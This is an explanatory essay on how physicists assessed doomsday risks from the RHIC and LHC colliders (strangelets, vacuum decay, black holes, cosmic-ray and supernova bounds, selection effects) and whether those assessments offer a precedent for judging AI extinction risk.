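# Particle collider catastrophe assessments as a reference class for AI extinction risk

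## Colliders, disaster scenarios and the idea of a reference class

A particle collider accelerates subatomic particles to nearly the speed of light and crashes them into one another so that physicists can study what comes out. Before two such machines started up, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in the United States and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) on the border of France and Switzerland, some people feared that the collisions might destroy the Earth. The laboratories asked physicists to assess the risk, and the physicists were nearly certain that the collisions were safe. The RHIC panel called the disaster mechanisms "firmly excluded by existing empirical evidence, compelling theoretical arguments, or both" (Physics Today, *Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC*, 2000). Ellis, Giudice and colleagues found "no basis for any conceivable threat" from the LHC (*Review of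 the Safety of LHC Collisions*, 2008).

Artificial intelligence now raises the same kind of question. Some of the people who build or study AI put the chance that it will cause a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills all or nearly all people, at 10% or more, yet development continues. If society wanted near-certainty of safety before it let two physics experiments proceed, does the same standard apply to the companies that train AI systems? One view is that it plainly does, since the same people would die in either case. The opposing view is that physicists could offer near-certainty only because similar events had already occurred billions of times in nature, and nobody can produce a comparable record for AI.

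### What the two machines do

In a collider, magnets steer two beams of charged particles around a ring in opposite directions and make them cross at a few points, inside large detectors. Most of the particles miss each other. When two collide, some of their energy turns into new particles, and the detectors record the new particles' tracks.

Colliding two beams takes far less energy than firing one beam at a target at rest. The LHC's designers planned for protons of 7 TeV each (a TeV is a trillion electronvolts, and 7 TeV is somewhat more than 7,000 times the energy equivalent of a proton's mass). A proton hitting a target at rest would need about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, some 14,000 times as much, to produce an equally violent collision. Cosmic rays, the fast particles that reach the Earth from space, sometimes carry that much. But the debris of a cosmic-ray collision flies onward at high speed,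 while anything heavy that a collider makes tends to move slowly, which matters a good deal to the safety arguments.

The energy of a single collision is tiny by everyday measures but unusually concentrated. Ellis and colleagues liken the energy of two colliding LHC protons to that of two colliding mosquitoes. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues point out in *Review of Speculative “Disaster Scenarios” at RHIC* that if total energy were the right measure of danger, hitting a fastball would be far riskier than any accelerator experiment.

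RHIC stood at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, in a ring 2.4 miles around. Its main beams were gold nuclei stripped of their electrons, the "heavy ions" in its name. Protons and neutrons consist of smaller particles called quarks, held together by gluons. A head-on collision of two gold nuclei brings hundreds of quarks together and melts the boundaries between the protons and neutrons. For an instant, this leaves a quark-gluon plasma, a state of matter that last filled the universe about a microsecond after the Big Bang. Making that plasma was the primary reason for building RHIC, according to the laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026).

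The LHC belongs to CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics near Geneva, and its ring is about 27 kilometres around. It mainly collides protons. Physicists wanted to use these collisions to test the Standard Model, their current theory of the basic particles and forces, and to find the Higgs boson, the one particle the theory predicted that had not yet been observed. The LHC also spends part of its time colliding lead nuclei, to make the same plasma as RHIC at higher energies.

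The concern is older than either machine. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees asked whether a collider could destabilize the vacuum of space. Construction of RHIC began in 1991, in a tunnel left over from a cancelled proton collider (Dunlop and Fischer, 2026, *The many lives of RHIC*). In July 1999, after alarm in the press, Brookhaven's director John Marburger convened the panel of physicists, and RHIC collided its first gold nuclei in 2000. CERN's first study group reported on the LHC in 2003 and its second in 2008. The LHC had its first beams in 2008 and its first collisions in 2009, and the discovery of the Higgs boson followed in 2012. RHIC made its last collisions on 6 February 2026. CERN switched off the LHC for an upgrade on 29 June 2026 and is due to restart it in 2030.

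### The three feared mechanisms

Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Black Holes at RHIC?* lists the scenarios that Marburger's panel had to consider: a black hole that would swallow ordinary matter, a transition of the universe to a more stable state, and a "strangelet" that would convert ordinary matter into something else.

A black hole forms when matter is packed so tightly that not even light can escape its gravity. A microscopic one that came to rest inside the Earth and took in matter faster than it lost energy would grow until it had consumed the planet. Jaffe and colleagues estimated how close RHIC would come to making one using the ratio 2GM/Rc², where M is the mass (or equivalent energy) in the collision, R is the size of the region that holds it, G is Newton's constant and c is the speed of light. A black hole forms when the ratio reaches 1. They put it at 10⁻²² for RHIC, on assumptions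 chosen to make it as large as possible. (The mass and radius they state, 10⁴ GeV and 10⁻¹⁵ centimetres, give a ratio nearer 10⁻³³, so their figure overstates the danger.) Ordinary gravity is also far too weak to make a black hole at the LHC. The worry there came from speculative theories in which space has extra dimensions and gravity becomes strong at very short distances. According to CERN's *The safety of the LHC*, even those theories predict that such a black hole would fall apart at once, so the disaster also requires assuming that it is stable.

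Vacuum decay is a stranger scenario. Physicists think empty space can exist in different states, somewhat as water can be liquid or ice. If our state is only metastable, it can withstand small disturbances, but a violent enough one might push a tiny region of space into a state of lower energy. The new state would then spread outward at the speed of light, so no warning could arrive ahead of it, and it would destroy the Earth and eventually all the matter it reached. On theoretical grounds, triggering this would probably take far more concentrated energy than RHIC could supply, but Jaffe and colleagues conceded that theory alone could not settle the matter. They relied on the fact that cosmic rays have been colliding throughout the history of the universe and the vacuum has not decayed.

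The panel gave most of its attention to strangelets, which are small lumps of a hypothetical matter with a large share of strange quarks. Ordinary nuclei contain only two kinds of quark, "up" and "down". The strange quark is heavier and normally decays in about a nanosecond. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that strange matter might nevertheless have lower energy than ordinary nuclear matter, and so be more stable. Ordinary nuclei could still survive if this were true, because a nucleus would have to convert many of its quarks at the same moment to become strange matter, and converting only one or a few raises its energy. The fear is that a strangelet could absorb nuclei one after another and turn them into more strange matter.

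Whether a strangelet could absorb ordinary nuclei depends on its electric charge. Nuclei are positive, so they would be attracted to a negative strangelet but repelled by a positive one, which therefore could not absorb them. Most theorists expect the charge to be positive. Equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks would be exactly neutral, but strange quarks, which are negatively charged, should be somewhat scarcer than the other two because they are heavier. Ellis and colleagues acknowledged that this has not been rigorously proven.

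### Five conditions for a strangelet catastrophe

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent became the most persistent critic of how the laboratories had handled the risk. Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, broke the scenario into five conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Stable strange matter exists.
2. Strangelets with negative charge have a "valley of stability", a range of compositions in which they hold together.
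3. The gold collisions planned at RHIC, with a total energy of about 40 TeV, could produce a negative strangelet that lasts long enough to matter.
4. That strangelet survives the further collisions that slow it almost to rest in the surrounding matter.
5. It then fuses with nuclei to form larger strangelets, still negative, in a runaway reaction that consumes the Earth.

Jaffe and colleagues listed four conditions, all about whether strangelets can exist and whether a collider can make a dangerous one. Kent later extended the analysis to what would happen after a collider made one.

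The evidence against the five claims is uneven. On the first, astronomers have searched hard for strange matter and found none, and rough calculations suggest that its stability is unlikely, though not impossible. The argument about charge counts against the second. The evidence is strongest against the third, since a strangelet needs cold conditions to hold together and a collision of heavy nuclei heats matter to more than a trillion degrees. Ellis and colleagues compared the odds to those of making an ice cube in a furnace. There is much less evidence against the last two. Kent judged that physicists generally find the arguments against the first three convincing, but that if those three were true anyway, the fourth and fifth would be plausible as well. Even then, a growing strangelet might reach a stable form with positive charge, which would stop the reaction.

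Multiplying a small probability for each condition gives the right answer only if the conditions are independent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the five had a chance of 1 in 100. If they were independent, the chance of all five would be 1 in 10 billion. If the last two follow more or less automatically from the first three, the chance is 1 in a million, ten thousand times higher. The first three are not obviously independent of each other either, because the case against them relies on one theory, quantum chromodynamics, at densities where nobody can calculate reliably from first principles. Jaffe and colleagues wrote that several independent and robust arguments would all have to be wrong at once. It is fair to ask how independent the arguments are, here and in any other safety case with several layers.

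### Reference classes and units of risk

A reference class is the set of past cases from which someone takes a standard or a probability for a new case. An insurer pricing cover for a 19-year-old driver looks at the claims of other 19-year-olds. It could instead look at the claims of people who drive the same car or live in the same town, and the price would differ. There is no rule for choosing the correct class, and much of the argument over any new risk is therefore about what it resembles.

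The relevant reference class for AI is the small set of activities that experts examined in advance for some chance of ending the world. Besides the colliders, its best-known member is the first atomic bomb test, before which scientists at Los Alamos calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. All of these activities went ahead and the world survived, but that record can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because there are only a handful of cases and a failure would have left nobody to count it. The class can instead offer a precedent for how to decide whether to go ahead.

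Comparing the cases requires common units. Risk per project is the probability that an activity causes a catastrophe at any time in its life, and risk per year is the probability in a single year. If a machine runs for ten years with a one-in-a-billion chance each year of destroying the Earth, its risk per project is almost exactly ten times its risk per year, or about one in 100 million. Multiplying that by the roughly 6 billion people alive when RHIC opened gives 60 expected deaths from the project, or 6 for each year it runs. This figure is an average over many imagined repetitions, since any one machine would kill either everybody or nobody. It allows a tiny chance of a vast loss to be compared with an ordinary industrial hazard.

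The units are easy to mix up because the RHIC figures cover the whole project, while safety regulators often set annual limits. A per-project figure also applies only to the project as it was assumed to run. Jaffe and colleagues assumed ten years of running and about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions. RHIC ran for 25 years, used several kinds of nuclei, and reached collision rates well above the original design. This problem is worse for AI because a figure for one model leaves out its successors and other developers' models.

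A second problem with comparing the numbers directly is that some are bounds and others are estimates. The RHIC figures derived from the survival of the Moon and stars are risk bounds, which the probability does not exceed if the assumptions behind them hold. Kent stressed that such a bound gives no information about how far below it the true risk is, and that the true risk may well be zero. A statement that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone is a risk estimate, an opinion about how probable the event is. A bound of one in a million is therefore a different claim from an estimate of one in a million, though Kent recommended treating the bound as the true risk when it is the only basis for deciding whether to proceed.

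### What a precedent can lend

Assessments of AI extinction risk can borrow two things from the collider assessments. One is a tolerable probability, the highest probability of catastrophe at which an activity may go ahead. The other is a way of reasoning about evidence when trial and error is too dangerous.

The record supports the first point less well than its reputation suggests. Jaffe and colleagues declined to decide what upper limit would be acceptable, and the LHC reviewers did not need one because they had concluded that there was no danger. Kent complained that nobody seemed to have seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe has to be, and then proposed limits far stricter than the RHIC bounds could meet. The reviewers reported near-certainty, but no authority had set that as a threshold beforehand. The concern had also been inconsistent. Jaffe and colleagues thought a dangerous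 strangelet was less improbable at the older, lower-energy accelerators at Brookhaven and CERN than at RHIC, yet they knew of no earlier detailed study of what a strangelet might do, even though those accelerators had already collided heavy nuclei. So the claim that society once held physicists to a strict numerical limit, and now exempts AI companies, goes further than the history supports. The history does support the weaker claim that once the question had become public, the laboratories did not treat "probably safe" as good enough.

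The reasoning is much better documented. The physicists spelled out the chain of events that a disaster would need and looked for the weakest links. They also looked for places in nature where the same conditions had already occurred, and asked what would have to be true for that evidence to be misleading. Ellis and colleagues thought the method could extend to other exotic phenomena, meaning other products of particle collisions. Analyzing the chain of events is fairly easy to apply to AI, but most of the difficulty is in finding comparable natural evidence.

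People who dispute the comparison often confuse the question of what probability of extinction is tolerable with the question of whether anyone can show that the probability is low. The tolerable probability depends on what would be lost and on what people stand to gain by taking the risk, so someone can argue for a looser limit on AI by pointing to larger benefits. The lack of evidence comparable to cosmic rays is a reason to doubt that anyone could show the chance of extinction from AI to be low, but not a reason to accept a higher chance.

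## What the survival of the Moon and stars shows about RHIC

Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei as well as protons, and some strike other nuclei with at least the energy of a RHIC collision. According to the cosmic-ray argument, RHIC must be safe because nature has made many such collisions and the Moon and stars survive. In the argument's simplest form, if nature has made N collisions of the relevant kind without a disaster, the chance of disaster per collision is probably not much more than 1/N. A collider that makes n collisions then has a chance of disaster not much above n/N. For RHIC, n was 2 × 10¹¹, the number of gold collisions Brookhaven planned over ten years.

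N is hard to choose because it should count only natural collisions that resemble the collider's in every way that matters, and only if someone would have noticed any disaster they caused.

### Vacuum decay

Piet Hut and Martin Rees first did this calculation for vacuum decay in 1983. A bubble of new vacuum would spread at the speed of light, so they counted the collisions in our past light cone, the region of space and time from which light has had time to reach us. A transition anywhere in that region would already have destroyed us. Jaffe and colleagues updated the count and got about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC energies, which gives a risk bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ for RHIC's planned run. Gold is about 100,000 times scarcer than iron among cosmic rays, and a gold–gold collision needs two gold nuclei, so the count falls by a factor of 10¹⁰ and the bound weakens to 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Nobody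 had directly measured how many nuclei that heavy arrive at such energies, so Jaffe and colleagues had to extrapolate from lower energies. Even if the extrapolation were wrong by several orders of magnitude, the bound would still be very small.

Cosmic-ray collisions test for vacuum decay as well as laboratory collisions do, because the new vacuum would spread from any collision that created it, however fast the debris was moving. They are not as good a test for strangelets, for which the speed of the debris matters.

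### Iron nuclei striking the Moon

A dangerous strangelet would have to form in a collision of heavy nuclei and then come to rest, intact, in ordinary matter. Cosmic rays that reach the Earth mostly hit the light nuclei of the atmosphere, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence that RHIC is safe. The Moon has no atmosphere, and at least 1.2% of the atoms in its rock are iron, by the lowest of six measurements from Apollo landing sites. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that iron nuclei with more than 10 GeV per nucleon (a nucleon is a proton or a neutron) hit iron on the Moon about 6 × 10¹⁰ times a second. The Moon therefore has as many of these collisions every three or four seconds as RHIC was planned to produce in ten years, and it has had about 10²⁸ of them in five billion years.

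Dividing one number by the other gives a bound of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. But 10 GeV per nucleon is roughly the energy of the AGS, Brookhaven's older accelerator. A cosmic ray hitting a nucleus at rest needs 20,000 GeV per nucleon to match a collision at RHIC, and cosmic rays that energetic are far rarer. RHIC also collided gold, not iron. The panel therefore worked out four cases, in which "gold" stands for all nuclei with more than 70 protons. Kent converted the results in the review's first draft (October 1999) into the same form as those in the revised version (May 2000).

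| Case | Collision that the Moon is assumed to test | Energy | Collisions in 5 billion years | Ten-year bound, first draft | Ten-year bound, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | iron on iron | AGS | 10²⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| II | iron on iron | RHIC | 2 × 10²² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| III | "gold" on iron | AGS | 10²³ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| IV | "gold" on iron | RHIC | 2 × 10¹⁷ | none | none |

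The panel took the strongest of these bounds, for iron at AGS energies, "very seriously". It believed that lower energies favour producing strangelets and that iron is a reasonable substitute for gold. Anyone who doubts either belief has to use a weaker bound. The table has no bound for gold striking gold, the closest match to RHIC, because the Moon contains too little gold to give a useful limit.

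### Fast and slow strangelets

Even the revised bounds are about a million times weaker than the collision counts alone would give, because a strangelet has to slow down before it can do any harm. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the collision's centre of mass moves forward at nearly the speed of light, and so does anything that forms at rest relative to it. A strangelet would have to pass through a lot of lunar rock to stop, and any collision with a nucleus on the way could break it apart. RHIC's two gold beams had equal energy and travelled in opposite directions, so the centre of mass was stationary in the laboratory. A strangelet that formed there could start almost at rest and stop in the surrounding concrete.

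Jaffe and colleagues give a formula for a strangelet's chance of surviving the slowdown. For a strangelet with the mass of 20 nucleons and a charge of −1, the chance is about 17% if it starts at a tenth of the speed of light, below one in a thousand at a fifth, and about 3 × 10⁻²⁴ at half. The number of strangelets that survive therefore depends almost entirely on how many start out slow.

Physicists expected that strangelets, if any formed, would mostly come from the fragments of the two nuclei, which keep roughly the speeds the nuclei had before the collision. On the Moon this helps the safety argument, because the nucleus in the rock was at rest and some of its fragments would be slow enough to survive. In the panel's model, between 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 3 × 10⁻³ of the lunar strangelets survive, depending on how sharply production falls off at the lowest speeds. The first draft used a figure near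 the bottom of that range. But the same model implies that RHIC's strangelets would also be mostly fast, and that at least 98% of them would break up. The revised version accounts for this, so its bounds are ten times tighter.

*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (1999), by the CERN theorists Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, departs from the usual expectation by supposing that strangelets form only at rest relative to the centre of mass. Every strangelet made on the Moon would then be too fast to survive, while every one made at RHIC would be slow enough, so the Moon's survival would be no evidence that RHIC is safe. Jaffe and colleagues called this assumption impossible to justify theoretically, but Dar and colleagues wanted a limit that did not depend on a theory of heavy-ion collisions.

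### Collisions in free space

Dar and colleagues treated collisions between cosmic rays as a natural version of a collider. Occasionally two heavy nuclei with nearly equal energies meet almost head-on in interstellar space. Their centre of mass then moves slowly, as at RHIC, so a strangelet produced at rest relative to the centre of mass would also move slowly. Thin interstellar hydrogen would stop it within about five million years. It would later be swept up with the surrounding gas into a new star and convert that star into strange matter.

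The calculation goes as follows. Let p be the chance that a single gold collision at RHIC energy makes a slow strangelet.

1. In ten billion years, collisions of this kind would leave about 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of the galaxy.
2. A star like the Sun forms from the gas in about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, so it would contain 10¹⁶ × p strangelets on average.
3. A galaxy of 25 billion stars would then lose about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p of them each year.
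4. Converting a star would release about 100 times the energy of an ordinary supernova, so astronomers would see it. A typical galaxy has fewer than five supernovae per thousand years, and Dar and colleagues judged that strangelets could not have added half as many again without anyone noticing.
5. It follows that p is below about 10⁻¹⁹.

RHIC's planned 2 × 10¹¹ collisions would therefore have at most a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of producing a dangerous strangelet.

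This assumes that a star converts quickly enough to explode. If it converted slowly, it would release the same energy as a long glow, and the limit would come from the observation that converted stars do not together outshine normal ones. That limit is the same if a star converts within ten billion years, roughly the time before the Sun swallows the Earth anyway. In the most pessimistic case, a star takes about 100 times as long to convert as the Earth would, which makes the limit 100 times weaker, or 2 × 10⁻⁶ over ten years. Jaffe and colleagues thought all of this too cautious. If iron collisions at AGS energies also count, the supernova bound drops below 10⁻²¹.

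The supernova argument also has a gap, because a strangelet might be only metastable, meaning that it eventually falls apart. If strangelets lasted longer than about a ten-millionth of a second but much less than the millions of years that a star takes to form, one made at RHIC could come to rest in the surrounding material and begin to grow, while those made in space would vanish harmlessly. The lunar evidence avoids this problem, since a strangelet on the Moon would have as much time to react as one at RHIC. But the lunar and supernova bounds both fail if strangelets are metastable and also form only at rest relative to the centre of mass. The panel conceded in its revised text that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit".

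Kent (2000) deliberately played devil's advocate in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, looking for further gaps. Even without strange assumptions about speeds, every lunar bound fails if collisions involving iron make dangerous strangelets much less readily than collisions of gold with gold. Dar and colleagues also assumed, by analogy with ordinary nuclei, that a strangelet survives collisions below a tenth of the speed of light. Their limit on p varies with the cube of that speed, so if the true threshold were ten times lower, the limit would be a thousand times weaker. Kent did not think any of these possibilities likely. But a bound of one in 50 million is useful only if the assumptions behind it are at least that secure, and neither group had tried to say how secure they were.

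A critic can always invent another loophole. Dar and colleagues described an extreme one in which strangelets stop being stable at about the mass of the Earth, so they could consume planets but never a whole star. They estimated that this would require tuning the underlying theory to about one part in 10⁴⁹, which is a good reason to ignore this loophole. Metastability needs no such coincidence, and Jaffe and colleagues themselves called it "less unphysical" than the assumption about speeds, though still highly contrived.

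### How much one surviving Moon can prove

Even if all the assumptions behind a lunar bound are correct, the survival of a single object is weak evidence against a moderate danger. If the expected number of dangerous strangelets over the Moon's lifetime is λ, the chance that there have been none is e^(−λ). The panel's bounds correspond to λ = 1, so if the true risk equalled the bound, the Moon would still have a 37% chance of surviving. A bound with 95% confidence requires λ = 3, since e⁻³ is about 5%. This makes each lunar bound three times weaker: 6 × 10⁻¹¹ for iron at AGS energies, 3 × 10⁻⁵ for iron at RHIC energies and 6 × 10⁻⁶ for gold at AGS energies. The supernova limit doesn't need this correction because it is based on the rate of explosions across many stars.

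A factor of three matters little next to the uncertainty about iron and gold, but the same arithmetic shows that both groups made a much larger mistake when they first described their results. In their first draft, Jaffe and colleagues assumed a value of p at which RHIC would be expected to make one dangerous strangelet in ten years, about 5 × 10⁻¹² per collision. They calculated that, at that value, the number of strangelets that would have survived on the Moon was about 10,000 for iron at RHIC energies and 50,000 for gold at AGS energies. The draft said that these numbers left "a comfortable margin of error".

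The margin was wrongly measured against a machine expected to make one dangerous strangelet. Such a machine has a 63% chance of making at least one, so it would more likely than not destroy the Earth. A margin of 10,000 below that gives a bound of about 1 in 10,000, or 600,000 expected deaths in a world of 6 billion people. The draft made the same mistake when it described Dar and colleagues' limit as 10⁸ times below the value "required for the safety of RHIC", because that value also corresponded to one expected dangerous strangelet.

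Dar and colleagues wrote that "it is safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Their limit allows up to 2 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous strangelets a year, or an average of one in 500 million years. If the true risk equalled that limit, running RHIC for that long would have a 63% chance of ending the world. Their pessimistic claim of five million safe years has the same flaw. The figures do support the claim that a disaster in the first ten years would be very unlikely. Kent pointed out the problem to them in January 2000.

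After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues removed the reassuring phrases, said they would not try to decide what limit was acceptable, and added the discussion of metastable strangelets. The summary in the first version had said that empirical evidence, theoretical arguments or both ruled out a catastrophe. The revised abstract instead described the survival of the Moon as "powerful empirical evidence", given "minimal physical assumptions". They also stressed that they did not consider the cosmic-ray bounds central to the case for safety.

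The table of lunar cases also shows how a risk bound differs from a risk estimate. Replacing iron cosmic rays with gold ones makes the bound 100,000 times weaker, but only because gold is scarce in space. The danger from RHIC is the same in both rows. Turning a bound into an estimate requires a judgment about how plausible the danger was to begin with. If a physicist thinks there is one chance in a thousand that collisions like RHIC's can make a dangerous strangelet at all, their estimate of the risk can be no more than about a thousandth of the bound. It will be lower still if they think the risk would probably be below the bound even if such strangelets were possible.

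### The separate case from theory

The panel claimed in both versions of its review that theory alone is enough to exclude the danger. This claim does not depend on the survival of the Moon or the stars, so gaps in the cosmic-ray argument do not refute it. Jaffe and colleagues were right that an assumption that removes a bound on the risk does not by itself make a disaster more likely. Kent agreed that the gaps did not affect the theoretical arguments.

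The theoretical case includes an estimate of the probability that RHIC would make a negatively charged strangelet. In the coalescence model, a strangelet builds up as particles in the debris stick together, and each addition makes the result rarer. Measurements at the AGS showed that each added nucleon makes it rarer by a factor of 50, and the panel assumed a further factor of 5 for each unit of strangeness. A negative strangelet with the mass of 20 nucleons would need 22 strange quarks. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that about one collision in 10⁴⁶ would make such an object, which gives a probability of 2 × 10⁻³⁵ for RHIC's planned run. They considered this a generous overestimate because it assumes that the particles always reorganize into strange matter once they come together.

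A second model treats the debris as a hot gas in equilibrium and calculates what should condense from it. For a harmless positive strangelet of the same mass with 16 strange quarks, Jaffe and colleagues reported a probability of one in 10⁴³ collisions from coalescence and one in 2 × 10²⁷ from the thermal model, a disagreement of more than 15 orders of magnitude. Either figure is small enough to be reassuring, and both models predict still fewer strangelets as the collision energy rises. But because the models disagree so widely, 2 × 10⁻³⁵ should not be read as a measurement of the risk. The panel also discussed a third mechanism, in which a plasma sheds other particles from its surface until mostly strange quarks remain. This is the only mechanism of the three that might make strangelets more likely at RHIC's higher energies. The panel considered it speculative and at odds with data from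 CERN, where the debris expands rapidly rather than cooling slowly from the surface.

The theoretical case gives much smaller risk estimates than the cosmic-ray argument, but it relies much more heavily on models. People wanted the cosmic-ray bounds so that they would not have to depend on theory to show that the planet was safe. Kent added that the two estimates cannot simply be multiplied as if they were independent, because the bounds also rely on theoretical assumptions about how strangelets form and behave.

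### Would survivors see anything else?

All of this assumes that a past disaster would show up in the record. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom questioned that assumption in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), because only survivors can look back at the record. Suppose that vacuum decay sterilizes a typical region of the universe every 10,000 years. Almost every planet would be destroyed long before it produced observers. In a large enough universe, a few planets would survive by extraordinary luck, and all observers would live on those. They would see billions of years without a catastrophe, and would be wrong to conclude that catastrophes are rare. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

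The effect weakens some of the evidence more than the rest. The supernova argument is largely unaffected, because a distant star could explode without harming anyone on Earth. The Moon's survival is weaker evidence, because its conversion into strange matter could release enough energy to sterilize the Earth. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore preferred evidence from objects whose destruction would not yet have affected life here. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter. A planet that had done so would keep its mass, and astronomers could still detect its pull on the orbits of the other planets. Astronomers have also seen planets pass in front of other stars, and they know of many stars more than ten billion years old.

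The survival of the Moon and stars can't show that vacuum decay is rare, because its destruction would travel at the speed of light and nobody could see it strike another planet and survive. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the Earth's formation date, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes were frequent, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, because those planets would have had much less time to be destroyed before intelligent life appeared on them.

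For example, suppose catastrophes strike any one place once every billion years on average, and two planets that formed four billion years apart need equally long to produce observers. The later planet has to survive four billion more years of danger, so its chance of producing observers is only e⁻⁴, or about 2%, of the earlier one's. Nobody knows how long intelligence typically takes to evolve, but that time does not affect the comparison. Tegmark and Bostrom applied this correction to an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each epoch and calculated how often an observer would find a planet as young as ours. The result rules out an average interval between catastrophes shorter than 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, and shorter than 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence.

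To apply this to colliders, they relied on the Brookhaven review for the assumption that natural events would trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. If natural catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years, the risk from accelerators is below 10⁻¹² a year, or below 10⁻¹¹ over RHIC's planned ten years.

For vacuum decay, a ratio of 1,000 to 1 is very cautious, because Hut and Rees's count implies that natural collisions outnumber RHIC's by far more than that. Putting the limit of one catastrophe per billion years into their calculation gives a ten-year bound of roughly 10⁻³⁵ for iron, which is only about ten times weaker than the figure that wrongly ignored the selection effect.

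For strangelets, however, the factor of 1,000 depends on the same assumptions about gold, iron and speed as before. In Dar and colleagues' worst case, a given star would pick up strangelets about 20,000 times less often than RHIC would make them. They could set a limit only because billions of stars can be observed at once. The figure of 10⁻¹² a year therefore resolves the objection about survivors but doesn't close the loopholes that Kent found.

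Kent (2005) immediately challenged the repair in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, arguing on 16 December 2005 that the step from frequent catastrophes to early civilizations did not follow from the stated assumptions. Kent withdrew the comment two days later. On 21 December, Tegmark and Bostrom posted a longer version that explained the argument more fully, and they thanked Kent, among others, for finding loopholes in the first. A sympathetic commentary on BioEd Online later misreported the result as one sterilized planet every 1.1 billion years, treating a bound as an estimate. The calculation is equally compatible with no planets being sterilized.

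Tegmark and Bostrom noted that the method does not generally cover disasters that only new technology makes possible, such as nuclear war or engineered microbes. It covers colliders because comparable collisions occur in nature, but it does not cover artificial intelligence.

### What RHIC's own record adds

RHIC had made more than 300 trillion collisions by the time it shut down in February 2026, according to the radio station WSHU (2026). That is about 1,500 times the number of gold collisions the panel had assumed, but the total also includes years of collisions between protons and between nuclei lighter than gold. Brookhaven National Laboratory reports 40 billion recorded snapshots of the matter that gold collisions produce, so the number of gold collisions lies between that figure and the overall total. The panel's bounds on lifetime risk are proportional to the number of gold collisions,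 so if RHIC made ten times as many as planned, each bound should have been ten times higher.

The Earth's survival is almost no evidence that the panel was right. Even ignoring the selection effect, which weakens the evidence further, 25 years without a disaster rule out only annual risks above about 12%, with 95% confidence. The panel's figures were millions of times lower, and a machine with a 1% annual chance of destroying the Earth would usually have run for 25 years without a disaster too.

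RHIC's measurements are more useful than its survival. Observers would survive the detection of a harmless positive strangelet, so a search that finds none is free of the selection problem. Earlier searches at the AGS and CERN had found no strangelets in up to a billion collisions. *Strangelet search in Au+Au collisions at √sNN = 200 GeV* (Abelev, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2007) reported that a search of RHIC's own gold collisions with the STAR detector also found none. Searches of this size cannot come close to establishing a limit of one in 10¹⁹ collisions, but they can test the models behind the theoretical case. Ellis and colleagues reported in 2008 that the particles measured at RHIC agreed well with simple thermal models, which predict that strangelets are very improbable. In 1999 the panel had to extrapolate from lower energies to apply those models to RHIC.

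## How the Large Hadron Collider review handled black holes

The RHIC panel could dismiss black holes with one short calculation, but that calculation assumed ordinary gravity. In theories that physicists began to take seriously in the late 1990s, gravity spreads into extra dimensions too small for anyone to have noticed. The Planck scale, the energy at which gravity becomes strong, would then fall from about 10¹⁵ TeV to perhaps 1 TeV, below the 14 TeV planned for the LHC's collisions. *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (Plaga 2008), a warning about the machine, cited a prediction that the LHC might then make up to one microscopic black hole every second.

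The physicists who made such predictions expected the black holes to vanish at once, and this was the main reassurance about their safety. It relied on Stephen Hawking's calculation in the 1970s that black holes evaporate. Quantum theory implies that pairs of particles keep appearing near a black hole's edge, or horizon. Sometimes one falls in and the other escapes, and the escaping particles, called Hawking radiation, carry energy away. The smaller the hole, the faster it should lose mass. Almost all physicists accept Hawking's result, but Ellis and colleagues acknowledged that no experiment had been sensitive enough to detect Hawking radiation directly.

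### The reviews of 2003 and 2008

CERN's first review, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003), was a 14-page report by six physicists, one of them from CERN. They considered strangelets, black holes, vacuum decay and magnetic monopoles. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), they argued that any black holes the LHC made would rapidly evaporate. Monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole, might make protons decay, but the physicists calculated that one would destroy only a microgram of matter before it left the Earth. They concluded that there was no danger.

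The physicists William Unruh and Ralf Schützhold then constructed a speculative model in which Hawking radiation might not occur. Unruh later called Hawking's derivation "nonsense" because it applies the theory where physicists know it fails, but he still thought the effect was "almost certainly right". *The Black Hole Case* (2009) nevertheless treats Unruh's work as having weakened the 2003 argument. In 2007, as journalists and the public asked about safety, CERN set up the LHC Safety Assessment Group, whose members were John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano, Igor Tkachev and Urs Wiedemann.

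"Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions" (2008) covered black holes, strangelets, vacuum decay and magnetic monopoles. It first compared the LHC's collisions with those caused by cosmic rays. Each of the LHC's two largest detectors expected about 10¹⁷ proton collisions over its lifetime, while more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays of at least the equivalent energy had struck the Earth. Cosmic rays had therefore repeated the equivalent of the LHC's programme about 100,000 times on the Earth and about a billion times on the Sun. This was enough to rule out danger from vacuum decay, and also from monopoles, because the Earth would have stopped any that cosmic rays made.

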